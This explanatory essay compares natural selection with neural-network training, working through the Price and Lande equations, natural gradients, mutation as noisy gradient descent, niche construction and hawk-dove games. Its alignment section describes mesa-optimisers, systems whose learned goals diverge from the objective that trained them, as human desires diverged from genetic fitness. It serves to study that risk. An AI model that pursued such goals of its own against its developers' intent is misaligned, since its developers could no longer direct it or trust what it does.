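# Natural selection as a training process that produces its own environment

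## What natural selection and model training have in common

In natural selection, inherited traits become more or less common in a population because their carriers leave more or fewer descendants. Training gives a machine-learning system, such as the neural network behind a chatbot, its behaviour by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its performance on a set of examples or tasks. Both processes produce working designs that nobody drew up in detail, so researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often reason from one to the other. For example, selection on reproduction produced humans, who want many things besides descendants, and training on a score might likewise produce models with aims of their own.

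Natural selection and model training can differ in where their tests come from. A training set can stay fixed while the model learns from it, whereas organisms face predators, parasites and competitors that are also evolving, on ground that earlier organisms have dug up, shaded or fertilised. Whether that difference matters depends on how similar the two processes are in other ways.

### Natural selection

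In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich take their definition of natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 reduced it to three conditions. The first is variation, which means that individuals in the population differ in build, physiology or behaviour. The second is differential reproduction, which means that the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment. The third is heredity, which means that the offspring of individuals who contributed a lot to the next generation tend to do the same.

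The list of conditions does not include DNA, so Boudry and Friederich treat selection as a process that can run on any material. They stress that the conditions are minimal and that real cases meet them to different degrees. Heredity, for example, has to be faithful but not perfect. DNA copying makes about one error per 100,000 nucleotides, and proofreading and repair remove at least 99% of those. The surviving errors are a source of new variation.

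A small worked example is the Moran model, which biologists use to study a population of constant size. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) runs it with 1,000 individuals, half of type A and half of type B, where A reproduces at twice the rate of B. At each step, a parent chosen at random, with As weighted double, produces a daughter of its own type, and the daughter replaces an individual chosen at random regardless of type. At the start, the parent is an A with probability 2/3, while the individual that dies is equally likely to be an A or a B. The number of As therefore rises by one with probability 1/3, falls by one with probability 1/6, and otherwise stays the same. Over many steps, this imbalance drives the B share to zero.

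No step in that procedure involves foresight or a comparison of the population with a target. The twofold advantage is a difference in *fitness*, the expected reproductive success of a type of organism in a given environment. The definition includes the environment because the same type can have high fitness in one place and low fitness in another. *Inclusive genetic fitness* is a broader measure that covers all copies of an organism's genes, including those passed on by relatives it helps.

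### Gradient-based training

A neural network is a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, of which a large language model has billions. The *loss function* is the number that training lowers, and it measures how badly the model does on its data. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of examples or situations from which the model learns. Training repeats one operation, the gradient step:

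θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss on the current examples. The gradient ∇L gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The minus sign moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the step size η keeps the move small.

A model with a single parameter θ predicts y as θ times x, and its only training example has x = 2 and y = 6. With θ = 1, the prediction is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of the error with respect to θ is −16. One update with a step size of 0.05 raises θ to 1.8 and reduces the error to 5.76. Further updates bring θ close to 3, where the slope is zero and θ stops changing.

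Gradient descent computes which direction would help before changing the model's parameters, whereas mutation produces variants regardless of whether they help, and differences in reproduction then determine which ones spread. The two processes are more alike mathematically than this contrast suggests, enough that *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes both with one law.

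### Outer and inner optimisers

Alignment writers use the same terms for both processes. An *outer optimiser* is a process that adjusts a design according to its results, such as natural selection or gradient descent. An *inner optimiser* is a product of the outer optimiser that itself searches for ways to reach goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls these the base optimiser and the mesa-optimiser.

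Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't qualify because the person who designed it did the searching. An image classifier with a low error rate usually doesn't search either. A network would qualify if it ran a planning algorithm that predicted where several plans would lead and chose among them. In biology, plants don't qualify, since they carry out heuristics that selection has already filtered. Human brains do run goal-directed searches, and the alignment worry starts from the possibility that the goals in those searches don't match the fitness by which selection shaped the brain.

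Natural selection may not count as an optimiser under this strict definition, because nothing in a population of rabbits stores an objective the way a training script stores its loss function in code. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this. They treat inclusive genetic fitness as evolution's objective only "to a first approximation", and in a footnote they present the comparison as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that inner optimisers can exist. Natural selection does fit the looser definition of an outer optimiser, which is a process that adjusts a design according to its results.

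### Matching the parts

| Evolution | Training | What they share | What is in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genome | Parameters | Each carries forward what earlier rounds retained | A genome builds a brain, which then does its own learning |
| Fitness | Loss | Each ranks designs by results (high fitness matches low loss) | Nothing in nature need compute fitness |
| Generation | Update | Each is one round of change | A generation sorts many variants, an update alters one model |
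| Environment | Training distribution | Each settles what counts as doing well | Organisms can change their environment |

Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life*, formalize most of this table but have no entry for generation and update. They divide a learning system into trainable variables, which learning changes, and non-trainable variables, which supply the criteria. In a neural network, the weights are trainable and the variables describing the dataset are not. In biology, the proteins that digest a food are trainable and the chemistry of the food is not. They convert fitness into a loss by taking its negative logarithm and multiplying by a "temperature" that measures how random the evolutionary process is.

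Researchers disagree about whether fitness should be compared to loss. Vanchurin's group defends the comparison in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021), arguing that a loss function can stand in for fitness quite generally. *Evolution is Driven by Natural Autoencoding* (2022) rejects it, arguing that evolution preserves interactions that keep repeating, without computing fitness or optimising anything ("what works, works"). The disagreement is partly about words, since a biologist can estimate fitness by counting descendants whether or not anything in nature computes it. But there is a substantive difference in that a developer writes the loss and can keep it constant for a whole run, while nobody sets fitness, and the ranking of types can change when the environment does.

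The genome is also an awkward match for a network's trained parameters, which look more like a brain that has already learned from experience. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes DNA as building a brain with a reward signal for, say, fatty food, after which the animal has to learn for itself which prey is tastiest. The genome and the brain therefore belong on separate levels.

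Comparing generations to training updates is difficult because selection needs a population, while a gradient run has only one candidate. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) keeps the population and treats each type as a hypothesis and its fitness as the likelihood of the evidence. Selection then follows the same equation as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs. Rappeport and Nitzan simulated selection among functions that turn environmental cues into phenotypes, with 2,000 functions at each level of complexity. In any one generation, the fittest function typically came from the most complex class, but it was a different function each time because it was fitting that generation's noise. The class that eventually took over was about as complex as the rule that defined the best response to each cue. Machine-learning researchers know the same effect as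 overfitting, so here the analogy predicts something about organisms, though only for a population of competing candidates.

A single training run does not meet Lewontin's conditions, because there is only one model, it has no offspring, and there is no variation to select from. Dan Hendrycks made the separate claim in 2023 that AI systems competing in a market will undergo natural selection, as some features get copied and others dropped. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is a marginal case of selection at best, because engineers choose the changes with foresight, often making large leaps and borrowing ideas across lineages.

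### Three kinds of environment

Pairing the environment with the training distribution leaves out the fact that environments change, and for different reasons. Lewontin put this into two coupled equations in 1983, one for the organism and one for the environment, each depending on both. Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021), in *The dual landscape model of adaptation and niche construction*, start from these equations. They work with the adaptive landscape, a picture in which height is fitness and populations climb, and distinguish landscapes that stay put, landscapes that outside factors such as the seasons deform, and landscapes that the organisms themselves deform. A version in discrete steps, with the outside forces made explicit, covers learning systems as well:

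P(t+1) = S(P(t), E(t))

E(t+1) = H(E(t), P(t), X(t))

P(t) is the population at step t or, in training, the model's parameters. E(t) is whatever outside the individual or the model bears on how well it does. S is the rule of selection or the training update, H is the rule by which the environment changes, and X(t) stands for outside forces. Everything then turns on H:

- The environment is *fixed* if H simply returns E(t).
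- It is *externally changing* if H ignores P, so that only E and X drive the change.
- It is *self-generated* if H depends on P, so that what the population or model was earlier affects the conditions or data it meets later.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In a single pretraining run on a fixed corpus, the environment is fixed. The developers collect the text beforehand, and changes to the model's parameters do not alter it. The model sees different passages at different steps, but their order does not depend on what it has learned.

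A species under a changing climate has an externally changing environment, provided that the climate takes its course whatever the species becomes. Drought may give deep-rooted plants an advantage, and the spread of deep roots will not bring back the rain. (A species whose activity altered the climate would fall outside this class.)

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives rewards and learns from the results, so it generates its own environment. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes. An agent that wanders near the entrance gathers data there, and once it has learned to get further, it gathers data from corridors it had never seen. The set of mazes is fixed, but the update uses the situations the agent actually meets, and their distribution depends on the agent's parameters.

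An environment that depends on the population can keep changing or settle at an equilibrium. In one of the models by Tanaka and his co-authors, P is the antigen of a pathogen (the feature that immune systems recognise) and E is the immune memory of its hosts. The pathogen's fitness is w(1 − exp(−(P − E)²/σ²)), where w is the fitness of a strain that no host has met and σ is the breadth of cross-immunity. A strain that hosts remember exactly has a fitness of zero. At a distance of σ from the remembered strain, fitness is 63% of w, and at 2σ it is 98%. Selection therefore pushes the pathogen away from what hosts remember, but host memory follows whatever strain is circulating, so the pathogen keeps evolving without ever reaching maximum fitness. In their model of bacteria that break down an antibiotic, weaker degraders can gain the advantage as the antibiotic is removed, because the ability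 reduces their fitness less, and the system settles at an equilibrium.

### How the comparison entered alignment writing

By 2002 Yudkowsky was writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he recalls that he then contrasted the blindness of selection with the foresight of intelligence, and says his earlier views collapsed when he grasped the general notion of an optimisation process. In November 2007 he set out the comparison for a wider readership in a series of essays. *An Alien God* discusses the apparent purpose in a rabbit's legs and a fox's jaws. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* takes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides the thesis that organisms carry out adaptations that worked in the past and do not pursue fitness as such. For example, taste buds steered people towards scarce sugar and fat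 fifty thousand years ago, and they still do so where calories are plentiful and harmful. *Thou Art Godshatter* concludes that selection's single criterion "was not faithfully transmitted" to the brains it built.

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* generalised from the human case, hypothesising that enough optimisation pressure on any system may turn it into an optimiser, a "daemon" of the process that shaped it. Under this hypothesis, humans are daemons of natural selection. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the Arbital article to "probably" 2016 and credits Wei Dai with a similar idea in a mailing-list thread. In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues set out to replace the term, which they found misleading and too anthropomorphic, and supplied definitions that apply to neural networks.

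The earlier texts repeatedly describe changes of environment, many of them caused by the organisms themselves. Humans make the ice cream that misleads their taste buds. In Arbital's version, human goals diverged from DNA replication after brains began to create and share ideas. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes foxes evolving to catch rabbits while rabbits evolve to evade foxes. Hubinger and colleagues write more abstractly of fitness "in some environment" and of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations that shaped a system and those it now meets. Their wording doesn't specify where the new situations come from.

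Some biologists study *niche construction*, in which organisms alter the environment that selects them or others. *Multiple routes to adaptation* presents their view that earlier niche construction produced the environment that now does the selecting. The traditional reply is that the traits that do the constructing, such as an earthworm's, are adaptations too, so selection still comes first. On either view, if selection makes much of its own environment, a model pretrained once on a fixed corpus is a poor counterpart to an evolving lineage, and other kinds of training may be better ones. This raises the questions of how much of the selection on each generation resulted from earlier selection, which learning systems have the same feedback, and which arguments from evolution still hold once that feedback is taken into account.

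## How selection resembles gradient descent in mathematical terms

A gradient step changes a model's parameters by a step size times a slope. Evolutionary biologists use an equation of the same form for the change in a population's average trait. Heritable variation takes the place of the step size, and the slope is the rate at which fitness rises with the trait. The derivation starts from an identity that George Price published in 1970.

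### The Price equation

Suppose that a population of birds contains several types. Type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population and has a trait value zᵢ, such as a beak length in millimetres. Its relative fitness wᵢ is its number of offspring per head divided by the population average, so w averages 1. One generation later, the descendants of type i make up a fraction wᵢqᵢ, and their beaks measure zᵢ + Δzᵢ, where Δzᵢ is any difference between offspring and parent. The average beak has therefore changed by:

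Δz̄ = Σ wᵢqᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Separating the terms that contain Δzᵢ from those that don't gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The first term is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when birds with longer beaks leave more offspring. The second is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighting each parent by its number of offspring.

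For example, suppose half the birds in a population have 9 mm beaks and leave one offspring each, and the other half have 11 mm beaks and leave three each. Their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. Long-beaked birds grow from half to three quarters of the population, which raises the average beak length from 10 mm to 10.5 mm, so the covariance term is 0.5 mm. If every offspring also had a beak 0.2 mm shorter than its parent's, the second term would be −0.2 mm and the average would rise by only 0.3 mm.

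The equation holds for any population because w is defined from the observed outcome, as the new fraction divided by the old one. Steven Frank, who builds on the equation in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes it as a notation for change that assumes nothing about how values change. For the same reason, the equation can't predict which beak length will spread next year without a further assumption about how fitness depends on the trait.

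### Lande's equation

When each bird's relative fitness is plotted against its beak length, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of Cov(w, z) divided by the variance of z. The covariance term therefore equals the variance times the slope. In the example, the variance is 1 and fitness rises by 0.5 per millimetre, so the covariance term is again 0.5.

The slope of a fitted line becomes a gradient under either of two conditions. If the birds differ very little, the line approaches the tangent to the fitness curve. If the trait follows a normal distribution, the slope equals the rate at which the logarithm of mean fitness, ln W̄, rises with the mean trait, however much the birds differ. This rate is the *selection gradient*, which gives the direction and steepness of the rise in average fitness as the trait changes.

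Offspring inherit only part of the variation among their parents, since some of it came from food or weather. G, the genetic variance, is the part that counts for the next generation, and the second Price term takes away the rest. What remains is the equation that Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

If the loss is −ln W̄ and the step size is G, this is the gradient-descent rule.

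Suppose the mean trait z̄ is 10 and the optimum is 12. An individual with trait z has fitness exp(−(z − 12)²/(2 × 9)), a bell curve with a squared width of 9. The trait variance is 1, of which 0.4 is heritable, so G = 0.4. Averaging the fitness curve over the population adds the trait variance to its squared width, giving 9 + 1 = 10. The logarithm of mean fitness is therefore a constant minus (z̄ − 12)²/20, and its gradient at z̄ = 10 is 2/10 = 0.2. The mean moves by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 in one generation, to 10.08.

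The Price equation gives the same answer as the sum of two terms. The parents, weighted by their number of offspring, average 10.2, so the covariance term is 0.2. Their offspring keep 40% of that advantage, so the second term is −0.12. In the next generation, the remaining distance is 1.92 and the step is 0.0768. If the variances stay the same, the distance shrinks by 4% per generation and halves in about 17 generations.

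Nobody sets G the way an engineer sets a neural network's learning rate. Selection also reduces variation as it acts. In the worked case, the trait variance among the selected parents, weighted by offspring, is 0.9 instead of 1, and mutation or recombination must replace what was lost for the process to continue at the same speed. If G were 0, the mean would stay at 10 however steep the slope.

For several traits, G becomes a matrix, with the heritable variance of each trait on the diagonal and the covariances between traits off the diagonal. Suppose beak length and beak depth each have a heritable variance of 0.4 and a covariance of 0.2, and the selection gradient is 0.2 for length and zero for depth. Length increases by 0.08, and depth increases by 0.04 because birds with genes for longer beaks tend to have genes for deeper ones. Optimisation researchers call a matrix that rescales and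 turns a gradient in this way a preconditioner.

### Selection as a natural gradient

The size of an ordinary gradient step depends on the units of measurement. If a researcher measures beaks in centimetres instead of millimetres, the slope per unit is ten times as large, and a step with the same η is a hundred times as long when converted back to millimetres. Lande's step is the same length in either unit, because G is a hundred times smaller in square centimetres, which cancels the increase.

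Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, explain why. They start from an infinite population with a fixed list of types, where type i has frequency pᵢ and growth rate fᵢ, and F is the average growth rate:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − F)

Types that grow faster than average become more common. The equation for this change can be rewritten as a gradient of F multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information. The Fisher information measures the distance between two populations by how different their frequencies are, so it doesn't depend on the units of the trait. A gradient corrected in this way is a *natural gradient*, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced to machine learning in 1998. Frank points out that, of all frequency changes of equal length by this measure, selection produces the one that raises average performance most.

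For a trait with a normal distribution, the natural gradient reduces to variance times slope, as in Lande's equation. Otwinowski and LaMont also work out what happens when selection continues for a time t without new variation:

μ(t) − μ(0) = (1/(tV) + C)⁻¹ f′

Here μ is the mean trait, V the initial variance, f′ the slope of the growth rate at the starting mean and C its curvature. If growth rate is the logarithm of the fitness curve in the worked case, and every type breeds true, then V = 1, f′ = 2/9 and C = 1/9. The mean has moved 0.2 by t = 1, 1 by t = 9, and almost exactly 2 when t is very large, which puts it on the optimum. That last value is f′/C, the step Newton's method would take, because the method divides the slope by the curvature to reach the top of a parabola in one step.

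A real population can't reach the large-t limit, because selection on a fixed list of types eliminates too many of them first. By t = 9 the variance has halved. In simulations by Otwinowski and LaMont, the effective number of variants fell rapidly as selection continued, and the normal approximation failed. They found that an intermediate amount of selection gave the most information about the shape of the landscape, because it favoured good variants while many variants remained.

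### Random mutation as noisy gradient descent

Selection among existing types doesn't explain how a process based on blind mutation could follow a gradient. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a simple procedure with a single neural network. At each step they added a random number with mean zero and variance σ² to every parameter and recalculated the loss. They kept every mutation that lowered the loss. If a mutation raised the loss by ΔU, they kept it with probability exp(−βΔU), so a larger β made this less likely.

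Suppose that there is one parameter and that the loss rises to the right with slope s. Every mutation to the left passes, and a small mutation of size ε to the right passes with probability of about 1 − βsε. Because some mutations to the right fail, the parameter moves left by βsσ²/2 on average. The factor of one half appears because the test affects only the mutations to the right, which are half of the total.

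On average, the parameters therefore follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise with variance σ² per parameter. (Grimmer, whose own derivation comes below, restates the learning rate without the one half.) If the procedure rejects every harmful mutation, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on the steepness. These results are exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations.

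Whitelam and colleagues checked this by training networks to reproduce a sine curve. The largest had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, and averaging 100 mutation runs gave almost the same network as gradient descent. In a test with a smaller network and β = 1,000, however, single runs looked little like the gradient-descent path, and only the average of a thousand runs matched it. An evolving lineage has only one history, so this result describes the lineage's overall tendency better than the particular path it takes.

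In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) reach a similar conclusion from population genetics. They start from the Gillespie-Orr model, in which a previously well-adapted organism searches for rare beneficial mutations after its environment changes. They assume one copy of each gene, strong selection, and mutations rare enough that each can spread before the next one arrives. Their algorithm tries random changes of limited size and keeps the best.

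They prove that the best change approaches the step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, in which each step uses a small batch of examples. Close to any point, a smooth loss surface looks like a tilted plane, so the lowest point within a small radius lies straight downhill. With enough random attempts, one will land near that point. The theorem requires the radius to shrink towards zero and the number of attempts to grow towards infinity.

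The number of attempts needed depends on the number of parameters. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the share of random directions that lie within a given angle of the gradient. With two parameters, a quarter of all directions lie within 45 degrees, but with a hundred parameters, fewer than one in ten quadrillion do. They note that infinite sampling is neither realistic nor necessary in practice. This is true, since even a direction at 80 degrees to the gradient improves the loss a little. But the theorem doesn't show that a population of realistic size finds the gradient of a large model.

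### One law for all optimisers, and a stricter test

Frank's law is the most general of the results. He splits any update into four parts:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance, and the metric M rescales it in each direction. The bias b includes changes that don't come from the current slope, and ξ is noise with an average of zero. In Lande's equation, M is the genetic variance and f is the selection gradient. In Newton's method, M is the inverse of the curvature. Plain gradient descent uses the same M in every direction. Momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next, is part of b.

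The law also explains how an equation about populations can apply to a single network. The change in a population's mean depends only on its variance, slope, bias and noise. If two populations have different members but the same values of these quantities, their means change by the same amount, and so do the parameters of a single network whose update uses those values.

Frank calls the law a mathematical structure and "not an empirical hypothesis". Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the law splits optimisers into parts without showing whether an evolving population could behave like them. He also objects to Whitelam's "temperature", which comes from physics and has no counterpart in population genetics. His own derivation starts from an asexual population in which genotypes are continuous numbers. Each generation, selection multiplies the share of each genotype by its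 fitness, and mutation then spreads the offspring around their parents with variance μ².

He follows one lineage within this population, a cluster of similar individuals with mean φ and variance V. As long as the cluster is narrow compared with the features of the landscape, its mean moves by V times the gradient of log fitness. Mutation keeps widening it, however, and eventually the approximation fails. Grimmer's remedy is to continue with a randomly chosen narrower cluster inside the old one. If the new cluster's variance is smaller by W, its mean will differ from the old mean by a random amount that also has variance W. This is his version of genetic drift, and its size follows from the bookkeeping:

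W = μ² − (V_new − V_old)

With μ² = 0.002, keeping V constant at 0.010 requires drift with a variance of 0.002. Lowering V to 0.009 requires a variance of 0.003, and raising it to 0.012 requires no drift. V can't rise faster than that, because a variance can't be negative. Since V is the learning rate, SGD with a given schedule of learning rates validly simulates a lineage if its noise has exactly the variance the schedule requires and the lineage stays narrow.

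When Grimmer sums all the lineages, weighting each by its accumulated fitness, the randomness disappears and he recovers the whole population exactly. At least for asexual organisms, this lets him reconcile the views of two founders of population genetics, Ronald Fisher, who described large populations whose fitness climbs predictably, and Sewall Wright, who described small groups that drift. On Grimmer's account, both descriptions can apply to the same population.

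Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, fails Grimmer's test. It scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients and adds momentum, so the parameters keep moving for a while even where the current slope is zero. A population where the fitness slope is zero can only drift, because selection has no fitness differences to act on. Grimmer therefore turns the momentum into extra variance along the direction of past steps. The lineage then responds more strongly if the current slope points that way, and not at all if the slope is zero. He also bases the scaling on earlier gradients only, because a lineage's variance must exist before selection acts on it.

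He tested the corrected version on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a narrow, curving ridge. The corrected version and ordinary Adam both followed the ridge. Plain gradient ascent with noise wandered at random because the narrow ridge limited V to 0.000003, well below the mutation variance of 0.0001.

With the correction, Adam could describe a lineage, but that isn't evidence that evolution works anything like Adam. The lineage has its variance structure because the researcher chooses which descendants to follow, and Grimmer states explicitly that the population at large need not have the same structure.

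| Result | Assumptions | What it establishes | Fitness or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Otwinowski and LaMont | Infinite population, fixed list of types | Selection follows the natural gradient of mean fitness | Constant over time, independent of frequencies |
| Whitelam and colleagues | One network, tiny mutations, an acceptance test | The average of many runs follows gradient descent | A fixed function of the parameters |
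| Kucharavy and colleagues | One gene copy, rare mutation, tiny steps, unlimited attempts | The best mutation approaches an SGD step | Estimated from a batch of data, the same for all candidates |
| Frank | None about the form of fitness | Every update splits into metric times force, bias and noise | Any |
| Grimmer | No sex, continuous genotypes, narrow lineages | SGD and related methods can simulate lineages, given the right noise | Can vary between generations, independent of frequencies |

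### What the equivalences leave out

The largest omission is sexual reproduction. Grimmer's lineages never exchange genes, so he can follow each one separately and add them up afterwards. In a sexual species, offspring mix the genes of two lineages, which breaks up combinations that worked well together. Kucharavy and colleagues assume a single copy of each gene and suggest treating the spread of one mutation through a sexual population as one long generation. This ignores what happens when several mutations spread at once.

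Otwinowski and LaMont note that recombination has an advantage over mutation, since under some conditions the offspring have the same average fitness and the same pattern of variation as their parents. A population stretched along a ridge in the fitness landscape would then produce offspring along the ridge, while a random mutation would probably move an offspring off it. But Otwinowski and LaMont acknowledge that those conditions hold only if genes don't affect one another's contribution to fitness, which excludes most landscapes. Their algorithm instead forms each new candidate from the whole population at once, and no organism reproduces that way.

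Genomes are also discrete. A mutation typically replaces one DNA letter with another, and there is no slope between them. Grimmer replies that the mathematics of quantitative genetics has always been continuous. Kucharavy and colleagues cite work by John Gillespie and Allen Orr showing that search among discrete sequences can lead to the same distribution of fitness gains as a walk in a continuous space. These are good reasons to use a gradient for the average of a trait that many genes influence, but they don't provide one for each position in a genome, and those positions are the closer counterpart of a network's parameters.

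The formulas also treat the slope as given, while a population has to find it through births and deaths. Chance can hide a small difference in fitness. Otwinowski and LaMont note that in the Moran model, a new genotype with a 1% advantage has a 99% chance of dying out. Miller-Dickson and colleagues measured the inefficiency by treating the share of the fitter type as the population's "confidence" that this type is fitter. An algorithm that used Bayes' rule on the same kind of births and deaths could become confident several times faster, although its confidence fluctuated more. The algorithm could reset the population at each step to the mixture whose next change would be most informative, but selection moves a real population away from that mixture as the fitter type takes over.

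Training avoids most of this inefficiency through backpropagation. The algorithm works backwards from the error to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it, so a single pass gives a slope for each of billions of parameters. An organism's survival is a single outcome for its whole genome, so a useful mutation in an otherwise unlucky animal disappears with it. Frank distinguishes the two processes by what is known at the start. A training algorithm has the rule for scoring performance and uses it to calculate the next state, whereas a population has only its states before and after, without "the hidden rules of change".

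When every harmful mutation is rejected, the formulas of Whitelam and colleagues give their 7,489-parameter network an average progress of about 0.4σ per attempt along the gradient. The random movement per attempt, over all parameters together, is about 61σ. Progress grows in proportion to the number of attempts and random movement only to its square root, so the two become equal after roughly 23,500 attempts if the gradient keeps its direction. Backpropagation obtains that direction in one pass. A large population makes many attempts in parallel, and recombination helps by testing the same gene in different bodies, but neither gives each gene its own slope in a single step.

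### How the proofs treat the fitness function

Grimmer's proof allows the most change in the environment. His fitness function can differ from one generation to the next, as it would for a species of bird whose successive generations hatch in a desert, a swamp and a city. In the classification used earlier, that is an externally changing environment. He rules out fitness that depends on how common other genotypes are, as do Otwinowski and LaMont. Whitelam and colleagues allow the loss to involve training data, or actions and states in reinforcement learning, but require it to be a fixed function of the network's parameters. Kucharavy and colleagues score every candidate on the same data. None of these four proofs covers a fitness function that changes because the population has changed. Frank's law does, but only because it holds whatever happens, so it doesn't show that the population is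 moving uphill on any function.

Suppose that the optimum in the worked case always lies 2 above the current mean, because individuals benefit from exceeding their neighbours. In every generation the gradient is 0.2 and the mean moves by 0.08, as before. After 100 generations the mean and the optimum have both risen by 8, and mean fitness is the same as at the start. A plot of mean fitness against the mean trait over that period would be flat, and anyone who took its slope for the selection gradient would predict no evolution. Lande's equation gives the right step only if one holds the optimum fixed when calculating the slope.

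When the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the first term is the variance in fitness. This term is never negative, so it always makes selection look like ascent. The second term contains any change in each type's fitness caused by changing conditions. Here it cancels the first term, so mean fitness does not change.

Grimmer's reconstruction fails for a different reason. If two lineages eat the same seeds, the fitness of each depends on the size of the other, so he can no longer simulate them separately and add up the results. The formula linking selection to Newton's method also fails, because it multiplies a fixed growth rate by elapsed time. In the procedure of Whitelam and colleagues, a small mutation would still tend to reduce the current loss, but their result that the average loss keeps falling requires the loss function to stay the same between steps.

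The resemblance still holds for a single step. Over one generation, selection moves the mean by the heritable variance times the slope under present conditions. A gradient step likewise uses the slope of the current loss, even when the model has influenced its own training data. The result of many steps depends on how the environment responds to each one.

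## When rivals are the environment

Most proofs that liken selection to gradient descent assume that a genotype has the same fitness whether it is rare or common. This is false for many traits, including the tendency to produce more sons or more daughters. In 1930 Ronald Fisher used this dependence on rarity to explain why many mammals produce about as many sons as daughters, even in species where most males never mate. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Parents who produce more sons then have more grandchildren, and males become more common until the advantage is gone. The same happens in reverse if females are scarce.

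Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection* because a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* traces its mathematical study to Fisher's argument, although Fisher did not describe it as a game.

### The replicator equation

The earlier equation for an infinite population, dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − F), gave each type a constant growth rate fᵢ. To include frequency dependence, each growth rate becomes a function of all the frequencies, where p without a subscript stands for the whole list:

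dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ(p) − F(p))

This is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978. Types that grow faster than average still become more common. But as they do, their growth rates change, and so does the average. In the earlier pair of equations for a population P and its environment E, P is now part of E.

*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys the replicator equation alongside other rules for how strategies spread, including one in which individuals switch to whatever is currently the best reply. The replicator equation is the closest of these to natural selection, because types spread in it only by out-reproducing others.

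### Hawks and doves

In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price published a game about animals that fight over a resource. A hawk attacks until it is injured or its opponent backs down. A dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. Suppose the resource is worth 2 units of fitness and an injury reduces fitness by 4. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 4, so the average change in fitness is −1. Two doves share the resource.

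| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff to a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 1 |

These payoffs are additions to a baseline fitness, so −1 means fewer offspring than usual. If hawks make up a fraction h of the population and animals meet at random, a hawk earns 2 − 3h on average and a dove earns 1 − h. The difference is 1 − 2h, and the replicator equation becomes:

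dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h)

In a population of doves, each individual earns 1 per contest. A single hawk earns 2, so hawks spread until they make up half the population, when both types average 0.5. The population's mean payoff is 1 − 2h², where h is the fraction of hawks, so it falls continuously as hawks spread, even though selection favours the type that is earning more at every moment.

The population also reaches this mix if it starts with too many hawks. If 90% of the animals are hawks, a hawk earns −0.7 and a dove earns 0.1, so doves spread and the mean payoff rises from −0.62 to 0.5. Whether selection raises or lowers the mean payoff therefore depends on the starting share of hawks.

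Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if no rare mutant can invade once almost everyone follows it. Attacking at random half the time is stable here, but neither pure strategy is. This result depends on an injury lowering the payoff by more than the resource raises it. If the resource were worth 6, hawks would take over completely and the mean payoff would drop from 3 to 1.

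### Trees and toxins

Competition for light can have a similar effect on plants. Suppose a bush surrounded by bushes ripens 10 fruits a year. A mutant with a trunk spends energy on wood, but it gets more light and shades its neighbours, so it ripens 12. Once all the plants have trunks, each still has to grow the wood but none gets extra light, so each ripens 7. A bush under trees ripens 3. Trees do better than bushes whether their neighbours are bushes (12 against 10) or trees (7 against 3), so they take over, and the average falls from 10 fruits to 7. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

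Those numbers are invented, but Kokko makes the same argument about real forests in *The stagnation paradox* (2021). A patch of ground receives the same amount of sunlight whether its plants are tall or short, but a forest has to build stems, so it turns that sunlight into seeds more slowly than a low mat of vegetation would. Crop breeders have used this to raise yields by selecting shorter plants.

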